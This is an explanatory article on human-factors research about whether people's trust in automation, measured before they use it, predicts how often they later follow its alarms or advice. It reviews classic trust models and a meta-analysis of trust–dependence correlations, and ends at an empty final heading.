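# Does trust in automation before use predict later compliance?

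## What are pre-interaction trust and compliance, and how are they measured?

Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, includes research on trust in automation. People who share a task with an automated system, such as an autopilot or a car's blind-spot warning, must decide how much to depend on it. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. People can also reject useful automation, as some paper-mill operators did with automatic controllers that could have helped them. Researchers have studied trust in such systems since the 1980s, mostly by asking people about it, often before they have used the system. If the answers predicted behaviour, designers could identify problems early and employers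 could select operators by questionnaire.

Suppose Anna, a trainee baggage screener, is about to work with a computer aid that raises an alarm when it detects a knife or a gun in an X-ray image. Before she starts, she fills in a trust questionnaire, and her answers average 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. She then works through 40 alarms, 32 of them correct, and sends 30 of the bags for a search. The 5.5 measures her pre-interaction trust, and the 30 out of 40 measures her compliance. Trust before use predicts compliance if, across many people like Anna, those with higher trust scores tend to comply with more of the alarms.

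### Trust as an attitude

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The agent can be a machine or another person. They chose "attitude" because earlier writers had variously used "trust" to mean an expectation, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or the risky act itself.

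To sort these out, Lee and See used a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Anna may believe that the aid catches most weapons (belief), feel that she can count on it (attitude), plan to search whatever it flags (intention), and then search the bag (behaviour). Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. For example, an operator may trust a system and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Trust also changes as the person watches the system work, so interpreting a trust score requires knowing when it was measured.

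### Trust before use and trust after use

Propensity to trust is a person's lasting readiness to trust people or machines, and it is the most general kind of trust a researcher can ask about. The 2025 validation study *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* measured it with a six-item scale about machines in general. People rated statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high" from 1 to 7.

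A researcher can also ask what a person expects of a particular system before using it. *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, a study of automated driving, attributes these expectations to the driver's general disposition and to indirect experience, such as what other people have said. In *More Than a Feeling*, Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021) had a household robot approach people in a laboratory. They distinguished propensity from "initial learned trust", which a person has before the interaction, and from "dynamic learned trust", which changes during it.

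Pre-interaction trust includes both propensity to trust and expectations about a system. It excludes anything a person reports during or after use, even when the wording is identical. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), for example, 240 participants first filled in a propensity questionnaire, then worked with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks: checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. Before each task, they estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the assistant would get the next item right, and rated the statement "I trust the system that will assist me in completing this task". They repeated both ratings after every trial.

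People who scored one point higher on the five-point propensity scale expected the assistant to be 8.43 points more accurate, so propensity and expectation are related but distinct. That figure pools the starting estimates from all three tasks. By the second task people had already used the assistant, and that experience carried over into their next estimate. When the estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, the starting estimate for the next was about 3 points higher. Strictly, only the estimate before the first task measures pre-interaction trust.

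In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) use the label "propensity to trust", which can be misleading because they measured pre-interaction trust in one system rather than a lasting trait. They showed people a short video about either police facial recognition or payment by face, then asked what they expected of that technology without having them use it.

Questionnaires given after a task are a bigger problem, since the answers may reflect what just happened. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), people compared pairs of faces with help from a simulated recognition system. In the first analysis, the questions about the system had come only after the task. The researchers named this as a limitation, and in a second experiment they asked both before and after. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust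 in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), participants completed the trust questionnaire only after inspecting 265 images. Certified screeners followed the aid more than students did but reported no more trust in it. This result cannot show how much the screeners trusted the aid before the task.

In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) counted thirty measures in the research literature. Sixteen are self-reports, nine are behaviours such as compliance, and the rest are bodily signals such as eye movements. Researchers most commonly used a scale they had made up themselves, often with a single question about how much the person trusts the system. Kohn and colleagues place propensity to trust before the interaction and perceptions of the system's trustworthiness before or during it, and they use "trust" only for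 what a person feels during or after use. On that view, Anna's 5.5 is closer to a belief about the aid's qualities than to a settled attitude.

### Compliance, reliance and dependence

Compliance is acting on an alarm or recommendation. Reliance, in this narrow sense, is taking no action because the system signals that all is well. In *Understanding Technology Acceptance*, Mayer, Rogers and Fisk (2009) give the example of a driver who starts to change lanes without checking the mirrors. If the car warns of a vehicle in the blind spot and the driver moves back, the driver has complied. If the car gives no warning and the driver completes the lane change, still without looking, the driver has relied on it. Dependence covers both compliance and reliance, as well as switching automation on or handing it a task.

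The distinction between compliance and reliance goes back to *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001), an experiment in which students watched for a signal with the help of a warning light. It matters because false alarms and misses can affect different behaviours. Mayer and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Sanchez in which people whose system gave only false alarms almost never complied with it but almost always relied on its silence. People whose system made only misses did the reverse. A single dependence score would hide the difference between these two groups. Later work found that false alarms can also lower reliance, so the separation is not always this clear.

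For X-ray screening, Chavaillaz and colleagues define compliance as the proportion of the aid's weapon signals after which the participant reported a weapon. Reliance is the proportion of its no-weapon signals after which the participant passed the image as safe. The aid was right 75% of the time but never missed a weapon, so its no-weapon signals were always correct. Participants could therefore safely rely on all of them, but complying with every weapon signal meant searching some harmless bags.

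Research on AI advice uses these terms more loosely. "Reliance" usually means accepting a recommendation, which is compliance in the terms above. Biswas and colleagues also use "reliance" for participants' choice between doing an item themselves and letting the AI do it, made before they saw the AI's answer. That is delegation, which belongs under dependence because participants had no recommendation to follow.

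### Two ways to score compliance

The usual score is simple:

compliance = alarms followed ÷ alarms given

Anna followed 30 of 40 alarms, so her compliance rate is 75%. But she might have searched many of those bags anyway. If she had already seen a knife when the alarm sounded, her agreement with the aid is weak evidence that it influenced her.

A stricter version asks the person for a judgement first, then reveals the system's answer, and counts only the cases where the two differ:

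strict compliance = switches to the system's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this the "switch fraction". A simpler, related measure is the "agreement fraction", the share of all decisions that match the system's, whether or not it raises an alarm. Suppose Anna and her colleague Ben each record a first judgement on every bag, and neither ever drops a judgement that the aid supports.

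| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms given | 40 | 40 |
| Already judged that there was a weapon | 25 | 10 |
| First disagreed with the alarm | 15 | 30 |
| Switched to the aid's answer | 5 | 20 |
| Alarms followed in the end | 30 | 30 |
| Compliance | 75% | 75% |
| Strict compliance | 33% | 67% |

Anna's two scores are 42 points apart. She and Ben tie on the usual score, although Ben was twice as likely to follow the aid when it contradicted him. If trust makes people more likely to follow an aid that contradicts them, a study that used only the usual score could miss the effect.

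The strict score rests on fewer cases, so one different decision would move Anna's score by almost 7 points, compared with 2.5 points on the usual score. It also needs a recorded first judgement. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed had participants give one. But a driver who hears a blind-spot warning has no time to record a judgement, so for many real alarms like this, only the usual score is available.

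Neither score measures whether the screener's decisions were correct. A perfect screener would follow the 32 correct alarms and reject the 8 false ones, scoring 80% on compliance. Someone who followed all 40 would score 100% but search 8 harmless bags. The 30 alarms Anna followed could all have been correct, or they could have been 22 correct alarms and all 8 false ones.

### Why compliance cannot stand in for trust

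Compliance is easy to record without interrupting the task, so it is a convenient proxy for trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that research on AI-assisted decisions often uses it this way. Kohn and colleagues give the example of a person who follows four out of five recommendations, which some analyses would report as a "trust rate" of 0.8.

But 0.8 is the person's compliance. If Anna's trust is defined as the share of alarms she followed, it will predict her compliance perfectly, and the same will be true for every person and system, whatever experiment is run. A researcher could instead measure trust from the first 20 alarms and compliance from the last 20. That would test whether people keep doing what they did before, which is worth knowing, but they would already have used the system when their trust was measured.

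Inferring a person's trust from their behaviour can also be misleading. Kohn and colleagues point out that busy operators may go along with a system because they have no attention left to check it, and that people tend to rely on themselves when the stakes are high. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to the AI more, partly because it was socially easier to approach. Their behaviour alone would have suggested that they trusted the AI more. The study relied on interviews and on students thinking aloud, so it shows that trust and use can differ, but not how often.

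Questionnaires also measure trust imperfectly, since people may misjudge their own attitudes. Kohn and colleagues recommend collecting both kinds of measure. Testing whether trust predicts later compliance requires measuring the two separately, with trust measured first.

### What a correlation means

Most studies of this question report a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1. It is close to 1 if the people with the highest trust scores also comply most, close to -1 if they comply least, and close to 0 if trust scores don't help predict compliance. Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is roughly how much of the difference between people on one measure goes along with their differences on the other. An r of 0.5 means 25% in common, and an r of 0.1 means 1%. In their first analysis, of 101 people, Carragher and colleagues compared how much more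 accurate each person thought the face-matching system was than themselves with how much the system improved that person's score. They found r = 0.23, or about 5% of variance in common. If both measures follow bell curves, about 57 of every 100 people in the top half on one measure would also be in the top half on the other, compared with 50 by chance. The link is real but a poor basis for judging any single person. Part of it may also come from what people had just watched the system do, since they answered after the task.

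## What does the classic model predict?

The expectation that trust predicts use grew out of research on process control, in which operators can run a plant by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In the late 1980s Bonnie Muir proposed that people come to trust such machines much as they come to trust each other. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, describes how Muir combined two existing theories. Barber's theory lists three expectations people have: that the world will keep working as usual, that others are competent, and that others will put their duties before their own interests. The theory by Rempel and colleagues describes how trust grows in close relationships. It starts with predictability (the partner behaves consistently), then moves to dependability (the partner is a reliable person) and finally to faith, which goes beyond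 the available evidence. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order.

In *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, Muir and Moray (1996) tested this theory with a simulated dairy. Operators had to heat milk enough to pasteurise it without burning it, and they could set the pump themselves or leave it to an automatic controller. The more they trusted the automation, the more they used it (a "high positive correlation") and the less closely they watched it. Muir and Moray concluded that trust ratings could help predict how operators would divide the work between themselves and the machine.

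But the operators gave their ratings after each session, so the correlation cannot show whether a rating given before the first session would have predicted anything.

Muir's predicted order was also wrong. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. When Jieun Lee rebuilt the simulated dairy and repeated the experiment, first with 12 male students and later with engineering students, dependability was generally the best predictor throughout.

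Lee and See explain Muir and Moray's reversed order by what operators knew at each point. New operators have read what the controller is for but have not seen it run, so they have to base their trust on its stated purpose until they see how it performs. If this explanation is right, trust scores from before and after use can have different bases, even when the questions are identical.

### Lee and See's feedback loop

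Lee and See describe a loop in which trust affects use and use in turn affects trust. For an operator at the dairy, it works like this:

1. The operator starts with some initial trust in the automatic controller. It comes from a general readiness to trust, experience with similar machines, and what colleagues and manuals say about this one.
2. Trust affects use. The operator weighs it together with self-confidence, workload, risk and the effort of switching the controller on, and forms an intention. If the operator has time to act on the intention, use follows.
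3. Use yields experience. With the controller running, the operator can see how well it works.
4. Experience changes trust. A fault lowers trust most strongly at first, and the effect then fades. The new level of trust feeds into the next decision about whether to use the controller.

This loop can make small differences grow. Suppose Carla and David work at the dairy, and both rate their own skill with the pump at 5 out of 7. Before starting, Carla rates her trust in the controller at 5.1 and David rates his at 4.9. If each relies on the controller only when they trust it more than their own skill, Carla switches it on and David runs the pump by hand. The controller works well, so Carla's trust rises to 6. David never sees it work, so his trust stays at 4.9 or falls, and the gap between them grows from 0.2 to at least 1.1.

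High trust can also sustain itself. People who trust a system check it less often, so their trust may keep growing even if the system occasionally fails. Lee and See think this feedback may explain why operators in some experiments ended up with either fully automatic or fully manual control.

They were more cautious about predisposition, writing that a small difference in it "may have a substantial effect" when it influences the first decision to switch the automation on. The closest evidence in their review is about early experience. Fox and Boehm-Davis found in 1998 that when a system was unreliable at first, people trusted and used it less even after it had improved. So a bad start can have lasting effects, but those people had already seen the system fail.

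The growth also depends on people learning about a system only by using it. Lee and See note that this is true of a pump controller, because an operator can't observe it while it is off. But when a system highlights possible targets on a screen, people can see how well it does even while ignoring it.

People may or may not find out whether an alarm they ignored was correct. If Anna, the baggage screener, waves a flagged bag through, she may never learn whether it held a knife, so her low trust can persist. But if the computer shows her the correct answer after every bag, she learns as much from the alarms she ignores as from the ones she follows. Her trust can then catch up with that of a colleague who started out more trusting.

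People who start out trusting a system don't always end up using it more. Lee and See cite a 2002 paper by Dzindolet and colleagues for the claim that people who expect perfect automation may stop using it once they see it make mistakes. They also cite a 1993 experiment in which Singh and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency to trust automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers caught 53.4% of its failures and low scorers caught 18.7%.

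Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. If so, trusting people might follow a good system more than others do and a bad one less. The model is consistent with a positive link, a negative link or no link between early trust and later use, so a single correlation can hardly refute it.

### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed 127 studies from 101 papers, covering research from January 2002 to June 2013. In each one, people had worked with an automated system to achieve a goal. Hoff and Bashir sorted the variation in trust into three layers:

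- **Dispositional trust** is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which can vary with culture, age, gender and personality. It is close to what this field also calls propensity to trust.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances. These include outside conditions, such as workload and risk, and the person's own state, such as mood and self-confidence.
- **Learned trust** comes from knowledge of the system. Its initial part draws on the system's reputation and on experience with similar technology. Its dynamic part changes as the person watches this system perform.

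A questionnaire given before use can measure dispositional trust and the initial part of learned trust. It will often miss situational trust, because the situation can change. Anna may fill it in when she is rested and unhurried, then face a long queue of passengers. The questionnaire can't measure the dynamic part of learned trust at all, because she has not yet seen the aid at work. So even a perfect questionnaire would leave out much of her trust when an alarm sounds.

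Hoff and Bashir also identified conditions that affect how closely behaviour follows trust, such as freedom of choice. If Anna's employer requires a search after every alarm, she and her colleagues will all comply with 100% of alarms however much they trust the aid, so there will be no differences in compliance for trust to predict.

The link between trust and compliance also depends on whether people can judge how much the system helps. A screener who never finds out how many weapons she would have caught alone has little basis for choosing between the aid's judgement and her own, so her trust in the aid may influence her decisions less.

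Lee and See also expect trust to have the most influence when a system is complex and imperfect, and when unexpected events force people to adapt. People then can't work through all the options, so they fall back on how they feel about the system. They have less need to rely on those feelings when a simple rule gives the answer.

### How strong a link does the model imply?

Lee and See do not say how strongly trust before use should correlate with later behaviour. They do report a 1994 study in which Lee and Moray followed operators of a simulated plant over time. Lee and Moray's equation accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in the operators' overall patterns of use, which corresponds to correlations of about 0.77 to 0.93. But the equation described trust and use as they changed during the work, and it showed that both have inertia, meaning they tend to carry on as before. Use is much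 easier to predict from what operators thought and did a moment ago than from only what they thought before they began.

The model suggests a much weaker link between trust measured by a questionnaire before use and later compliance. Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance", and other influences affect every step between a general attitude and an action.

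Suppose that general propensity correlates at 0.6 with trust in a particular aid, that this trust correlates at 0.6 with the intention to follow the aid, and that the intention correlates at 0.6 with compliance. If each step affects only the next one, the correlation between the first and the last is the product of the three:

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22

Even if each of the three links is a fairly strong correlation of 0.6, general trust in machines and later compliance correlate at about 0.22, so they share about 5% of their variance. Asking people about the particular aid instead removes the first link and raises the correlation to 0.36, or about 13% of shared variance. The 0.6 values are invented, but any chain of imperfect links weakens in this way.

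The first link may be especially weak. Lee and See report that people's general trust and their trust in something specific do not appear to be consistently linked. Their evidence comes from trust in people and organisations, where trusting an employer, for example, is different from trusting a supervisor. Muir and Moray found something similar with machines. Operators who lost trust in one function of a component also trusted its other function less, but their distrust did not extend to an independent component or to other systems.

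The link may also weaken with time. Drawing on research about human relationships, Lee and See expect predisposition to matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as the relationship goes on. A more recent model from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence* (2025), similarly predicts that general beliefs about AI shape people's first impressions of a system, then lose influence as people learn more about it.

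This is hard to reconcile with the idea that small early differences grow, though both could happen under different conditions. Initial trust should matter less and less if people see how a system performs whether or not they use it, but it can keep mattering if refusing to use the system cuts them off from further evidence. Lee and See do not say which is more common, and only experiments that follow people over time can settle the question.

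Even where differences do grow, the loop magnifies the first decision, and trust is only one influence on that decision. If Carla had rated her own skill at 6 instead of 5, she would have run the pump by hand, as David did, despite trusting the controller more than he did. Her trust score would then have given the wrong prediction. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had already warned that people's use of automation is hard to predict, because the factors that can influence it, such as trust, mental workload and risk, interact, and because individuals differ greatly.

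### From the model to a forecast

Some later researchers have gone further and concluded from the loop that people who are more predisposed to trust a system are more likely to comply with it. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023), in *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, describe this as a common hypothesis in research on AI that adapts to its users. Someone with a strong predisposition to trust follows the system's first recommendation. If the system is reliable, the result is probably good, so the person's trust rises and they comply again. Someone less trusting is more likely to refuse the first recommendation, and so less likely to build trust this way. If so, a short questionnaire given beforehand should predict who will comply.

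Such a forecast would be useful because a robot could then explain its recommendations more fully from the start when a new teammate is sceptical.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, reviewed behavioural measures of trust and found that they rest on a shared assumption that people who trust a system are more inclined to follow its recommendations. This is close to Lee and See's original theory, as long as trust means what the person feels about that system at the time.

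The stronger reading goes beyond Lee and See's argument by using a general disposition to forecast behaviour over a whole session, although they expected the influence of predisposition to fade. It also extends their argument from switching on a controller to following recommendations, where people may be able to learn about the system without complying. And it turns a possibility they described into a general rule.

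Lee and See also offered no method of measuring trust, as Gurney and colleagues point out, so researchers borrowed general-purpose scales. One popular choice is the Disposition to Trust inventory, 12 questions that McKnight and colleagues developed for research on online shopping. McKnight and colleagues checked the answers against what people said they would do on a website, such as buying something or sharing personal information, but did not observe whether people followed through. Gurney and colleagues found no publication that had validated the inventory for work with AI. They cite some studies with robots in which it had predictive value and others in which it had none. In their own tests, it predicted compliance less well than people's early behaviour did.

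A weak correlation between such a questionnaire and later compliance would count heavily against the stronger reading, but much less against Lee and See's model. The model would have a more serious problem if people were free to choose and their trust in the system at the moment of decision still did not predict what they did at all.

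## How strong is the link when studies are pooled?

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies, usually giving more weight to larger ones, so it estimates a correlation more reliably than a single study of a few dozen people. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed the correlations between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it. They describe the average correlation as "quite low" and conclude that people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more.

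The review accepted trust questionnaires from any point in a study, so this average may combine ratings people gave before using a system with ratings they gave during or after use. Neither this review nor, it appears, any other meta-analysis published by December 2026 estimates the link separately for trust measured before use.

The article's abstract gives no figure for "quite low". Patton's (2023) doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, contains an earlier version of the review. It reports an average correlation of 0.15 and lists every correlation behind it. The article's average may differ somewhat, since the two versions are not identical. For example, the article compares how strongly automation reliability affects trust and dependence, which Patton had not been able to do in the dissertation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg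 (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, say the article found no significant correlation across studies. That could be consistent with an average near 0.15, because a small average may not be statistically significant when individual results vary widely.

### How Patton chose the studies

Patton expected a moderate correlation between trust and dependence, and set out to measure it. Researchers who use dependence as a measure of trust instead treat the correlation as if it were 1.

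She searched Google Scholar, the journal *Human Factors* and the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting. She paired "trust" with "dependence", "compliance" or "reliance", and repeated the searches with "workload" and "reliability" added. She kept only published, peer-reviewed papers.

Each study had to include a trust questionnaire and a direct record of behaviour, such as switching the automation on or agreeing with it. Patton left out papers that reported only how accurate people's decisions were, because accuracy alone does not show whether someone followed the aid. She also separated monitoring (how much people look at the automation or check its data) from other forms of dependence.

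The correlations compare people with each other, which is the right comparison for judging whether a questionnaire can identify who will comply.

Individual correlations ranged from -0.23 to 0.71, with a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 0.27. An average correlation of 0.15 means that trust and dependence share about 2% of their variance. In the discussion, Patton reports the average as 0.13 without explaining the difference, but both figures are small.

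Patton had to leave out many papers because they lacked the summary statistics she needed. This could bias the average. If researchers are more likely to report a correlation when it is significant, the reported correlations will tend to be too high.

### The studies behind the average

The correlations, apart from those for monitoring, come from ten papers. Two are from the 1990s, by Lee and Moray (1992) and by Muir and Moray (1996), whose simulated dairy the previous section described. The others are by Davenport and Bustamante (2010), Wang and colleagues (2011), Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), Chien and colleagues (2020), Tenhundfeld and colleagues (2020), Wickens and colleagues (2020), Huegli and colleagues (2022), and Pharmer and colleagues, who first published their result in 2021. Rearranged by type of behaviour, Patton's 25 correlations look like this:

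| Study | People | Compliance | Reliance | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and colleagues | 360 | 0.30, 0.09 | | |
| Chien and colleagues | 3 groups of 120 | 0.27, 0.17, 0.44 | | |
| Davenport and Bustamante | 100 | -0.06 | 0.17 | |
| Huegli and colleagues | 98 | -0.22, -0.03 | 0.20, 0.13 | |
| Huegli and colleagues | 58 | -0.11 | 0.14 | |
| Wiczorek and Meyer | 80 | not significant, no figure | 0.31 | |
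| Pharmer and colleagues | 72 | 0.45 | | |
| Wickens and colleagues | 26 | | 0.47 | |
| Wang and colleagues | 26 | | 0.11, 0.21 | |
| Wang and colleagues | 25 | | 0.15 | |
| Tenhundfeld and colleagues | 23 | | | 0.47 |
| Lee and Moray | 18 | | | -0.23, -0.18, -0.17 |
| Muir and Moray | 6 | | | -0.16, 0.71 |

The highest and lowest correlations both come from small samples. Muir and Moray's correlation of 0.71 between trust and use is based on only six operators, so its 95% confidence interval is wide. The values reasonably compatible with the data run from about -0.24, a weak negative link, to 0.97, a nearly perfect positive one.

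Even among the samples of more than 50 people, correlations range from -0.22 to 0.45. Chance alone would very rarely produce so wide a gap between samples of that size, so the true link probably differs from one situation to another.

Chien and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They found a correlation between trust and compliance of 0.30 when the degree of automation was lower (9% of variance shared), but only 0.09 when it was higher (less than 1%). A system that only diagnoses a problem has a lower degree of automation than one that also advises what to do.

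### What a correlation of 0.15 means in practice

Suppose an employer picks two screeners at random and predicts that the one with the higher trust score will comply more. If the correlation is 0.15 and both measures follow bell curves, the prediction will be right about 55 times in 100. Tossing a coin would be right 50 times. The formula is:

share of correct predictions = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The questionnaire also does little to help predict one person's compliance rate. Suppose screeners follow 75% of alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If Anna's trust is one standard deviation above average, which puts her above about 84% of her colleagues, the best prediction for her is 77%, compared with 75% without her trust score. Using trust scores for every screener would reduce the typical error from 15 points to 14.8.

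The average is also lower than the 0.22 for general propensity and the 0.36 for trust in a particular aid in the previous section's invented example, where every link had a strength of 0.6. If trust in an aid affects compliance only through the intention to follow it, and the two links are equally strong, a correlation of 0.15 would mean that each link has a strength of about 0.39.

### What happens when compliance is counted alone?

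Patton's average combines compliance, reliance and use. Separating them requires a recalculation from her table, which gives these results:

| Correlations included | Number | Simple average | Weighted by number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 | 25 | 0.145 | 0.165 |
| Compliance | 10 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Compliance, without Chien and colleagues | 5 | 0.01 | -0.01 |
| Reliance | 9 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
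| Use | 6 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Patton calls her 0.15 a weighted average. It is closer to the simple average (0.145) than to the average weighted by sample size (0.165), but the difference hardly matters.

The average correlation between trust before use and later compliance depends heavily on one paper. Chien and colleagues supply five of the ten correlations and 72% of the weight. Without those five, the weighted average falls from 0.16 to -0.01.

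Their influence comes partly from double counting. Three groups of 120 make 360, so the same 360 people probably each appear three times, once in the correlation for the lower degree of automation, once in the one for the higher degree, and once in the one for their own group. Other papers also seem to contribute several correlations from the same people. The sample sizes for all 25 correlations add up to 2,132, but the studies probably involved only about 900 different people.

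Apart from the results in Chien and colleagues, the only positive compliance correlation is the 0.45 from Pharmer and colleagues. The other four come from just two papers and are negative, though mostly close to zero.

A random-effects average is better suited to results this varied because it allows the true correlation to differ between studies, which keeps one large study from dominating. Averaging the correlations that seem to come from the same people leaves five groups. Their average correlation for compliance is about 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from -0.23 to 0.39, so the evidence in the table is compatible with a weak negative link, no link or a moderate positive one.

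Including Wiczorek and Meyer's unreported compliance result would not change the weighted compliance average much. They reported a significant correlation between trust and reliance but gave no figure for the correlation between trust and compliance, which was not significant. With 80 people, a correlation that is not significant at the usual 5% level must lie between about -0.22 and 0.22. Adding any value in that range would leave the average between 0.14 and 0.16, or between -0.04 and 0.03 if Chien and colleagues' study is excluded.

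A more important problem is that one of the reliance correlations, the 0.47 from Wickens and colleagues, may be mislabeled. It appears to come from an experiment in which students steered a simulated ship and could follow or reject an aid's advice to turn. Following that advice is compliance under the definitions used so far. Reclassifying this result would raise the random-effects average for compliance from 0.09 to 0.14, but the interval would still include zero.

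Trust seems to be more closely related to reliance than to compliance. All nine reliance correlations are positive. Davenport and Bustamante measured both behaviours, as did Huegli and colleagues in two samples. In all three cases, trust correlated positively with reliance and negatively with compliance. Wiczorek and Meyer found a significant correlation only for reliance. An average for dependence as a whole may therefore overstate how well trust predicts whether people follow alarms.

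### When did people report their trust?

Patton found that few experimental papers specified which type of trust they measured. Her table does not record when people filled in the questionnaires, so it cannot show whether earlier ratings predict behaviour less well than later ones. Other descriptions give the timing for some of the studies. Muir and Moray's operators rated their trust after each session, and Pharmer and colleagues asked about trust only at the end.

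In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, 72 psychology students steered a simulated ship through 40 encounters with another vessel. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. It gave the wrong advice in 4 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. After each encounter, the students received a score for safety, efficiency and following the rules of navigation.

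At the end, participants answered five questions on a 10-point scale, including "Did you trust the automated system to give accurate advice?" The next question asked whether they had followed the advice. Trust correlated with actual compliance at 0.45, the highest correlation with compliance in Patton's table.

Pharmer and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 56 students, again asking about trust at the end. Half the students saw how confident Caskade was in each recommendation. Trust and compliance correlated at 0.59 in that group and 0.67 in the other.

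Pharmer and colleagues describe these correlations as relatively low, since even 0.67 leaves more than half of the variance in compliance unexplained. But the correlations are three to four times Patton's average.

The timing of the trust ratings may be part of the reason. Trust could have led students to follow the aid, but good results from following it could also have raised their trust. In the first experiment, students who complied more got better total scores (r = 0.62). Students may also have judged their trust by remembering how often they had followed the advice. Neither effect could have influenced a rating given before the first encounter.

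For this reason, a correlation based only on ratings from before use would probably be lower than one based on ratings from afterwards. But the studies also differed in their tasks, systems and participants, so comparing Pharmer and colleagues' results with the pooled average cannot show how much the timing of the ratings matters. Researchers could test this fairly by having the same people rate their trust before and after using a system, then comparing how well each rating matched their behaviour.

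### Trust and monitoring

Only one correlation in Patton's table is for trust labeled "dispositional", which is close to propensity, and it concerns monitoring. In a study of 35 people by Hergeth and colleagues (2016), those with higher dispositional trust tended to monitor the automation less (r = -0.25). The correlation for situational trust was almost the same (r = -0.27).

Patton averaged these two with two other monitoring correlations and got -0.14. She then removed a study by Pak and colleagues (2012) because its participants had to ask for extra information before deciding whether to accept the automation's advice, which takes more effort than glancing at a display. The remaining three correlations averaged -0.31, which means that trust and monitoring shared about 10% of their variance. Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust.

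The evidence is thin, because two of the three correlations apparently come from the same 35 people in Hergeth and colleagues' study, and the third comes from Muir and Moray's six operators. Monitoring is also a poor substitute for compliance, because a person can score high on both. A baggage screener, for example, could check the X-ray image carefully every time the aid raises an alarm and still search every bag it flags.

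### Why the best-known meta-analyses don't settle the question

Several larger meta-analyses examine what makes people trust a system, not what people do once they trust it. The two are easily confused. Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, writes that trust in AI directly influences whether people follow its suggestions, citing a 2011 meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues and another review. But Hancock and colleagues pooled studies of how people, robots and their surroundings affect trust in robots.

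*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer and colleagues, 2016) extended that work to automation in general. Across 63 correlations from 16 studies, the average correlation between trust and the factors that might influence it was 0.34. The average was 0.41 for features of the automation and 0.16 for characteristics of the person.

The 0.34 is more than twice Patton's average, but the two figures do not conflict because they measure different relationships. Suppose Anna's employer replaces an aid that is right 60% of the time with one that is right 90% of the time. Most screeners will probably trust the new aid more, so automation reliability and trust will be strongly related. But among the screeners using the new aid, those who trust it most may comply no more than the others.

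Multiplying the two averages would give the correlation between those factors and compliance only if the factors affected compliance entirely through trust. But a better aid could also change behaviour directly, for example if screeners learn which of its alarms are usually correct.

On average, a person's characteristics are only weakly related to trust in a system (0.16), so a questionnaire about general propensity to trust may be a poor guide even to that trust, let alone to compliance. But the average combines many characteristics, and propensity could be more closely related to trust than the others are.

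In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) looked for factors that predict trust in AI and grouped them into those of the person, the AI and the context the two share. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) reported an average correlation of 0.194 between trust and the explainability of AI. That figure could help a designer decide whether to add explanations to increase trust, but it does not show whether users who trust the AI more will follow its advice more often.

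### Why there is no pooled estimate for trust before use

Yu's own meta-analysis comes closer, because it covers the consequences of trust in AI as well as its causes. It includes 592 results from 120 studies in 104 articles. Yu also tested whether four features of a study, called moderators, made a link stronger or weaker: how trust was measured, whether the AI had a physical or virtual body, the study's design and where it took place. None of the moderators was whether people reported their trust before or after using the AI, so an average across all the studies would have the same problem as Patton's.

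A meta-analysis of this link would need to include only studies in which people rated their trust before receiving any advice from the system. It would also need to separate people's general propensity to trust automation from their expectations about the particular system, because Lee and See's model gives reason to expect a weaker link for propensity. It would need to average the results for compliance separately from those for other outcomes, counting each group of people once.

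Patton asks researchers to publish the correlation between trust and dependence whenever they have measured both, even if it is not the main subject of the study. If they also stated when they had asked about trust, later reviewers could calculate the missing pooled estimate for trust before use, provided enough of the studies were large enough to detect a weak link.

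## Does a trust questionnaire predict compliance better than a person's first choice?

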